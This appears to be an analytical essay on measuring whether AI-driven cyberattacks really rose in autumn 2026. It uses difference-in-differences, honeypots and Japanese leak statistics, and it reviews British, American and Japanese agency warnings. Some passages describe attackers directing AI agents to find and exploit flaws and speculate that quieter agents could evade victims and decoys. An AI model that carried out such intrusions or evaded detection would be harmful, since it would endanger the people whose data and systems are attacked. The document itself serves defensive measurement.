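If AI is driving a rise, attacks that benefit a lot from AI should grow faster than attacks that don't. Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. Suppose recorded attacks of an exposed type, such as phishing in languages the criminals don't speak, rise from 400 to 600. Over the same period, attacks of a comparison type, such as floods of traffic from rented networks of hacked devices, rise from 1,000 to 1,200. Then

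(600 / 400) / (1,200 / 1,000) = 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25

Without AI, we would expect the exposed attacks to have grown by the same 20% as the others, to 480. The remaining 120 put the total 25% above that. This comparison removes the effects of both better detection and growth unrelated to AI, as long as each affected the two types equally. No other test on this list removes growth unrelated to AI.

The comparison has to use ratios because better recording multiplies a count. If recording improves by a fifth, 400 records become 480 and 1,000 become 1,200. The counts for both types actually rose by 200, so subtracting one increase from the other would wrongly give an effect of zero.

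With counts of this size, the 95% interval for the excess is about 7% to 45%, accounting only for chance. If AI also raised the comparison attacks by 5%, the real increase in the exposed attacks would be about 31% (1.25 × 1.05 ≈ 1.31).

Choosing the two groups is the hard part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a table listing the recent trend in each major type of threat and the evidence that AI contributed. Phishing and deepfakes, theft of data and passwords, and the development of new attacks are all rising, with some evidence of AI involvement in each, so they are candidates for the exposed group. The other group needs attacks that AI barely helps, which are getting harder to find as models improve. An analyst should choose both groups before seeing the counts, because it is easy to find two attack types that diverged and then attribute the difference to AI.

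Better detection can easily affect the recording of the two attack types differently. Suppose companies install AI-based email filters, and the share of phishing attacks that reach the records rises from 20% to 25%, while recording of the comparison attacks does not change. The 400 earlier phishing records then represent 2,000 attacks and the 600 later ones represent 2,400. That is a rise of 20%, the same as in the comparison group, so the whole 25% excess came from the filters. A tool that searches for traces of AI, such as model prompts inside malware, has the same effect, since it finds additional cases only among attacks that use AI.

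Defenders' AI can also hide the effect of attackers' AI. If attackers' AI would increase successful phishing by 25% but defenders' AI stops a fifth of those attacks, the effects cancel (1.25 × 0.8 = 1) and the two types grow at the same rate.

Attackers who switch methods change the counts in both groups. Without AI, 480 phishing attacks and 1,200 comparison attacks are expected. If criminals use phishing instead for 100 of the comparison attacks, the counts become 580 and 1,100. The total is still 1,680, but the formula gives 1.45 / 1.10 = 1.32, an apparent uplift of 32%. Attackers can change methods for reasons unrelated to AI. In one traffic-monitoring company's data in Hiesgen and colleagues' study, direct attacks overtook bounced ones in 2021, when network operators were making bounced attacks harder. An analyst should therefore check the combined total as well as the ratio.

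Mosk's study uses this design, though it measures defenders' use of AI. Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from China, so those companies could not get the model and served as a comparison group. Disclosures by both groups had fluctuated around their 2025 averages until early 2026, which makes it more believable that they would have stayed level without the launch. Mosk also found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules at the time of the launch, which would have made the American firms' increase look too large.

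Even so, the programme may also have affected the comparison group. Once it began, independent researchers who had previously searched only the participating firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it. Their reports on other companies' software rose to about 2.5 times the earlier number, as they moved to code the model had not searched. To the extent that they moved to Chinese products, the programme raised the comparison group's count, and the study underestimates the programme's effect. The Chinese firms also had other AI models, so the study estimates the effect of one model over its rivals, not the effect of AI.

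Researchers cannot divide criminals by access to AI, because criminals ignore providers' terms and can download open-weight models. But researchers can still check earlier trends. If phishing was already outgrowing the comparison attacks by 8% a year before attackers had useful AI, and later outgrew them by 25% in a year, an analyst should attribute a relative increase of at most about 16% to AI (1.25 / 1.08 ≈ 1.16).

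### What each test should show

In this table, "better detection" means that victims notice more of the attacks against them, and "more reporting" means that they tell someone about more of those they notice:

| Test | More attacks | Better detection | More reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged honeypots | Rise | No change | No change |
| Long outages | Rise | No change | No change |
| Insurance claims per policy | Rise | Small rise | Little change |
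| Survey estimate | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Records divided by survey estimate | No change | No change | Rises |
| Severity of recorded cases | Rise at every level | Mostly mild or long-hidden cases | Mostly mild cases |
| Capture–recapture total | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Exposed compared with comparison attacks | Exposed rise more if AI is the cause | Equal rise, unless detection targets AI | Equal rise |

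Better detection is harder to rule out than more reporting. Surveys and overlapping lists can both identify a rise in reporting, but better detection changes their results in the same way as more attacks. Only honeypots and outcomes that nobody can overlook clearly separate more attacks from better detection, though data on severity can help somewhat.

The results will often conflict, partly because several causes can operate at once. If honeypots log 10% more attacks, official records rise by 40% and long outages stay level, the most likely explanation is a small rise in attempts, more reporting or detection, and little change in serious harm. Mengesha and colleagues face the same problem in their framework for AI incidents. They draw thousands of values from the plausible range of each estimate and count how many show each trend. Draws in which a trend is too small to matter count as "unclassifiable".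 This is a legitimate result, because an analyst who had to choose between "attacks rose" and "detection improved" would often be guessing.

### When a real rise stays hidden

Records can also understate a rise. Between 2007/08 and 2012/13, recorded crime in England and Wales fell by 32%, while comparable crime in the survey fell by 19%. The police figures exaggerated a real fall, probably because recording standards had slipped. If crime had instead risen slightly, the same slippage would have made the records show a fall.

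Stealthier attackers could hide a rise in attacks from cyber statistics. If AI helps intruders imitate ordinary staff, victims notice fewer intrusions. A 20% rise in attacks would leave the recorded count unchanged if the share recorded fell from 15% to 12.5%. The rise wouldn't show up in the survey either. Honeypots might show it, unless the same AI also helps attackers avoid decoys. Otherwise the evidence arrives late, as investigators find old intrusions and the count for a past year keeps growing for longer than it used to.

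When victims and investigators are overloaded, their records can miss a rise in attacks. Suppose a response firm can handle 500 cases a year and receives requests for 100 severe and 400 mild ones. The next year it receives 150 severe and 600 mild requests. It takes all the severe cases and fills the remaining places with 350 mild ones, so its caseload is still 500 although requests have risen by half. The firm's records show severe cases up 50% and mild ones down 12.5%, the opposite of the pattern that better recording produces. The number of clients it turned away would show the rise directly, but firms rarely publish that.

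### Measuring whether defenders are winning

Jason Healey of Columbia University has argued for years that governments need measures of the whole system instead of figures about individual companies. He and Jain group the indicators under threat (what attackers have to do), vulnerability (how weak the targets are) and consequence (how much harm results). For each, they state what should happen if defenders are gaining ground, then look for existing data. They cite Google's count of 97 zero-days (flaws that attackers used before the developer had a fix) in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. Without a framework, no one can tell from that rise whether attackers had become more active or defenders had become better at catching them.

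The last column below gives another possible cause of each trend:

| Indicator | Trend that Healey and Jain report | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Time before victims notice an intruder | From over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen | A different mix of clients and cases |
| Scanned applications without a major common flaw | 32% in 2020, 52% in 2025 | More careful companies buying scans |
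| Median time to fix serious flaws found in tests | From 112 days in 2017 to 37 | More careful companies buying tests |
| Payouts for catastrophic incidents | Falling | Narrower insurance cover |
| States of emergency over cyber attacks | None before 2015, rising since | Governments readier to declare them |

Healey and Jain found that indicators of threat and vulnerability had improved, but that those of consequences mostly had not. They admit that much of the data has problems and rely on agreement between sources that use different data. Schneier, in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, quotes Healey's principle that "trends are what matter, not specifics". This holds if the share of incidents that gets recorded is constant, because it then cancels out of the trend. But several of these indicators come from security companies whose customers change every year, so the share may not stay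 constant. Agreement between such companies is reassuring only if their customers haven't all changed in the same way. The blog post *Lockbit, a study in public health* objects that public counts of one gang's victims differ so much that it is hard to judge whether anyone is winning.

The same trend can also support opposite conclusions. In 2025, Healey and Jain treated faster exploitation of newly published flaws, down from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023, as a good sign, because quicker patching may have forced attackers to hurry. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, cited a gap of three hours as a danger, since organisations take 243 days on average to patch. He now expects AI to favour attackers in the near term by finding flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Both readings are reasonable, and choosing between them requires data on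 the time to patch as well as the time to exploitation. If patching is getting faster, attackers are probably hurrying because they must, and if it isn't, they are getting better.

A Lawfare article on measuring system-wide progress recommends choosing the indicators, sketching how each has moved so far, and then stating hypotheses about how they should behave. The order matters most when people already expect AI to cause a surge. Before a new model is released, researchers who want to measure its effect could write down which attack types should grow faster, by how much, and what unchanged honeypots should record if only detection has improved.

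## Was the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 real?

In autumn 2026, agencies in Britain, Japan and the United States warned of attacks by people using AI. Recorded attacks in Japan rose so steeply that better recording is unlikely to explain the whole increase, and investigators there found that some attackers had used AI. The British and American warnings did not include comparable counts.

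### The British and American warnings

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used agent frameworks built for security testing. The agency named six of these frameworks and said Artex was the most prominent. Press accounts of the statement give no number of attacks. Outsiders also cannot check the classified intelligence that partly informs the agency's formal assessments, such as *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028.

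The American statements are vaguer about trends. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI warned on 5 December of AI-enabled campaigns, under way since at least October, against government, police and other critical sectors worldwide. The FBI had said in November that attackers had been using Artex since at least August. In the week of the December warning, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Without a count, and one from an earlier period to compare it with, that statement doesn't show a rise.

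The FBI's warning used the term "SI-enabled" because an executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Anyone who counts official warnings or complaints by searching for "AI" will miss those that use the new term.

Security companies have mostly counted attackers. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an agent to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker enter database commands through a website's input. The case shows what an agent can do with little guidance, but the number of groups being tracked can rise just because analysts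 learn to recognise them.

### Japan's reports of unauthorised access

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026). On 28 October the commission released monthly figures for the first time, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*:

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | More than 1 million people affected | Number affected unknown |
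|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

The figures cover unauthorised access of every kind, whether or not the attacker used AI, and include suspected leaks. They leave out public bodies, as well as banks, telecom companies and others that report through a ministry.

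Companies filed 5.6 reports a day from April to June and 51.9 a day in October, a 9.2-fold rise. (The rise would still be 7.8-fold if they had filed 200 a month in spring, which is more than they filed in any of those months.) If the number of attacks did not change, the share of attacks recorded must also have risen 9.2-fold. That share can't exceed 100%, so it must have been below 11% in spring, or below 13% if companies had filed 200 reports a month.

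A share that low is possible. If victims noticed a fifth of thefts and reported half of those, they reported 10% of all thefts. But then nearly every victim in Japan would have had to notice and report the theft in October. If half did, which is still a lot, the share in spring must have been about 5%.

The 11% limit also assumes that October's reports are about October's attacks. The commission counts a case in the month when it first hears of it, so companies that searched their logs in October could have added months of old intrusions. Let r be the recorded share in spring, so that the true number of attacks is 5.65 / r a day. Suppose companies found every attack of those 16 days and every unreported one from the previous 90 days, which is as far back as many logs go. Then

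(5.65 / r) × [16 + 90 × (1 − r)] = 830

which gives r = 45%. With a backlog that large, attacks could have stayed level even if companies were already reporting almost half of them in spring. No real search is so thorough. If the spring share was 20% and companies found a tenth of the backlog, that would add about 200 reports, compared with the 740 or so above the spring rate.

### Did the warnings cause the reports?

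Japanese companies had reasons to search for intrusions. The National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対応特設サイト* lists notices to businesses from nine public bodies and expert organisations between 7 and 13 October. One notice asked companies to check their contractors and access logs, according to Hayashi (2026), in *国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい事案受け注意喚起 「いつ攻撃受けてもおかしくない」*. Detection probably improved during the second half of the period the commission counted.

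However, the rise began before any of these notices. The daily number of reports had been climbing since May, and in September, still before the notices, it was 33% higher than in August. Companies filed 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year and passed that number in the first six months of this one. If they had kept reporting at September's rate until 6 October, they would have had to file 77 reports a day over the next ten days. Daily figures would show whether they did.

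A new law also took effect on 1 October. It obliges designated companies in 15 infrastructure sectors to report signs of attack to the government, according to ISR's *月間サイバー攻撃レポート 2026年11月（2026年10月の状況）* (2026). This is separate from the duty to report leaks to the commission. ScanNetSecurity, a Japanese security news site, puts the number of designated companies at 258. Even if each had also sent the commission one extra report, excluding those reports would still leave a 6.3-fold rise.

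The size of the leaks is stronger evidence of a real rise. Between spring and October, reports of leaks affecting up to 100,000 people became seven times as frequent, and reports of those affecting more than a million became 18 times as frequent. The second figure is uncertain, with a range of about 8 to 42, because only seven such leaks were reported in spring, but the largest leaks still grew at least roughly as fast as the small ones. Greater willingness to report would have added mostly small leaks, though better detection could have added large ones too. The widely quoted total of 260 million people affected adds little evidence because it counts many people more than once, as Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) points out.

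The share of reports with an unknown number of people affected rose from 6% in spring to 24% in October, possibly because nervous companies were reporting before they knew whether they had lost any data. Excluding all reports with an unknown number from both periods still gives a 7.5-fold rise.

### One supplier or one product

The commission notes that when a company hands its data to a contractor, both may report the same leak. One attack on a supplier could therefore account for hundreds of reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that on 13 November, after the commission's count ended, an attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, leaked data from about 2,200 companies. If all of those companies reported it, the attack would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. The article also cites MM Research Institute,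 which counted fewer than 10 breaches a month at providers of business cloud services until the summer, and 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds.

The best indication of the suppliers' role in October comes from ISR, a security company that counts attacks disclosed in the media. It counted 114 that month, compared with an average of 30 a month over the previous six. In 31 of the 114 (27%), the attackers got in through a cloud service, a contractor or another company in the same group, compared with only three attacks in the previous six months combined. If such attacks also made up 27% of the commission's October reports, the other reports still rose 6.8-fold. To explain the whole rise, such attacks would have to make up about 89% of the October reports.

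Excluding the supplier attacks, ISR's own count rose 2.8-fold. Transport and communications companies made up 46 of the 114 victims, and ISR suspects that some of them shared a system that attackers had broken into. Removing these companies as well as the victims of the supplier attacks leaves at least 37, about 1.7 times the earlier monthly number. ISR resumed its monthly report with this issue after a pause, so it may not have searched for the earlier attacks as carefully. Journalists had probably also become more interested in data leaks by October.

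ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026) reports that a third series, which covers listed companies and their subsidiaries, had already set a record by the end of October. The series includes lost data as well as attacks. All three series record many of the same events, and the same publicity affects them all, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real rise than it appears.

A flaw in one widely used product is a less likely explanation, because the victims seem to have had similar kinds of weakness in different software. JPCERT/CC's *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, describes attackers who took apart Android apps to find the server interfaces the apps use, then tested those interfaces for flaws. The National Cybersecurity Office also describes attackers who search public websites and apps for any way in, then quickly steal personal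 data, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026).

The same attackers may still have been behind these incidents. In *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* (2026), the web security company Cyber Security Cloud traced what looked like a single attacker who switched between 326 internet addresses in about 40 minutes. If a few attackers like this caused most of the rise, it is real but could end with a few arrests.

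### Noisy tools

The British agency added that current agent frameworks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier. An agent that tries every known trick on every machine a company has online sets off more alarms than a person who logs in with one stolen password. When attackers switch to such tools, victims notice more attacks even if there are no more of them. Suppose victims notice 20% of quiet attacks and 80% of noisy ones:

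| | Attacks by people | Attacks by agents | Noticed by victims | Agents' share of those noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| Agents take over 200 attacks | 800 | 200 | 320 | 50% |
| Agents become as quiet as people | 800 | 200 | 200 | 20% |
| Quiet agents double their attacks | 800 | 400 | 240 | 33% |

In the second row, noticed attacks rise by 60% although the total doesn't change, and agents appear to be behind half of attacks but are actually behind a fifth. This could explain part of Britain's "marked rise". Between the second row and the last, attacks increase by 20% but the number victims notice falls by a quarter. If reports of AI-assisted attacks fall in 2027, that may be because better tools have made the attacks harder to notice.

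Threat analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, so analysts can no longer recognise an attacker by looking for the same program across attacks.

### How much of the rise did AI cause?

The best evidence that attackers used AI in Japan comes from JPCERT/CC, which examined servers that attackers may have used. It confirmed that attackers had used AI to scan for known flaws and to attack through apps' server interfaces. But it describes only a few servers, one of them not directly connected to the Japanese leaks, so its findings don't show what share of the 830 reports involved AI. The National Cybersecurity Office considers it highly likely that attackers used AI to research targets and break in.

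Cyber Security Cloud's evidence is weaker. The attacker it traced made more than 1,200 requests in 40 minutes, or about one every two seconds, which an ordinary script can easily do. The company was more struck that the attacker seemed to judge each response before choosing the next step. That resembles how an AI agent behaves, but a patient person with a good script could do the same.

The British agency said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get. It also credited the tools with "an uplift in capability", meaning speed, persistence and low cost. These statements are compatible because a forgotten password or an unprotected interface may have been exposed for years when nobody had time to look for it. If an agent finds it in minutes, AI caused the incident even though any competent hacker could have done the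 same.

AI may only have made some of these incidents happen sooner. If a person would have found the same flaw in 2028 without AI, then AI added an incident in 2026 and removed one in 2028. Former NSA official Rob Joyce compares the coming years to a forest fire that also clears the brush. If many incidents were moved forward in this way, multiplying one bad month by twelve would overstate the yearly uplift.

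The models can't easily explain the timing. According to Loui, many groups use older models that anyone can download, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and these were available well before September. The Artex framework, which the FBI has traced back to August, fits the timing better. The British agency blames such frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

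When two causes work mostly in combination, the effects of removing each one add up to more than the total increase. Suppose there would be 100 incidents a month with neither models nor frameworks, 110 with models alone, 105 with frameworks alone, and 300 with both. Removing the models would prevent 195 incidents and removing the frameworks would prevent 190, though the whole increase is only 200. The AI uplift is 195 incidents over a baseline of 105, or 186%. An AI company that shut down every resold account would prevent far fewer than 195, because many attackers would switch to an open model.

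A rough calculation for Japan can start from the 6.8-fold rise that remains without supplier attacks. If the warnings doubled the recorded share and attacks would have grown by 30% without any additional use of AI, then

6.8 / (2 × 1.3) = 2.6

so greater use of AI would have raised attacks by 160% between spring and October. If the recorded share tripled and other growth was 50%, the increase would be about 50%. These inputs are guesses. Also, attackers were already using AI in spring, so neither result measures the uplift over a pre-AI baseline.

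### Which tests can be run now?

The Japanese commission could do the most to improve the count, using information that companies probably already give it. Counting leaks by the date of the intrusion would remove old cases found in log searches from the October figure. Counting each attack on a supplier once would remove the duplicates. The commission will need to do this before it publishes figures for November, or reports of the KARTE attack could obscure all other incidents.

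Honeypot operators can immediately compare the attacks they recorded this autumn with those from spring, but an ordinary decoy website may miss attackers who start by taking apart a company's Android app. A decoy for these attackers would need its own app.

Japanese police received a record 123 ransomware reports in the first half of 2026, according to Akinai (2026), in *サイバー攻撃と情報漏えいの全体像 ランサム被害は最多123件、入口はVPNと委託先*. The National Cybersecurity Office describes ransomware in October as continuing at a high level, while attacks on web systems surged. If police figures for the second half confirm that ransomware did not surge too, a general increase in reporting would be a poor explanation for the rise in web attacks, because it should also have raised ransomware reports. Better detection could still explain the rise, because victims notice ransomware even without it.

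British officials could search logs from before September for the traces that Artex and similar tools leave. If they find many old cases, part of the rise came from people learning what to look for. The government's yearly survey of businesses is too slow to help, since its next results will probably not come out before spring 2027.

Long outages are a poor measure of attacks this autumn, although a rise in them is normally hard to confuse with better detection. Johnson reports that US policymakers are investigating outages that seem to have come partly from companies rushing to patch flaws found by AI, and that officials attributed most of the recent disruptions to technical faults. A simple count of outages would treat damage from AI-driven defence as damage from attacks.

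### Confidence in each country's rise

Attacks on personal data in Japan very likely did increase, with a probability of perhaps 95%. The rise began before the warnings, included the largest leaks and remains large after removing a plausible share of supplier attacks. Attacks probably at least doubled between spring and October, though a ninefold increase is unlikely. AI very probably contributed, but nobody has published the data needed to tell whether it caused most of the increase.

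The agency hears from victims directly and can name the tools used, so attacks by AI agents in Britain probably rose. It is much less clear that the total number of attacks rose, since attackers may have replaced methods that are hard to detect with ones that are easier to detect.

The US statements establish that AI-assisted attacks are happening, but the dates they give are only the earliest that officials know of. An increase in the United States is more likely than not, mainly because attackers in several countries are using the same tools and the servers that JPCERT/CC examined were also attacking services outside Japan. CISA could strengthen that case by publishing how many incidents it handled each month and how many of them involved AI tools.
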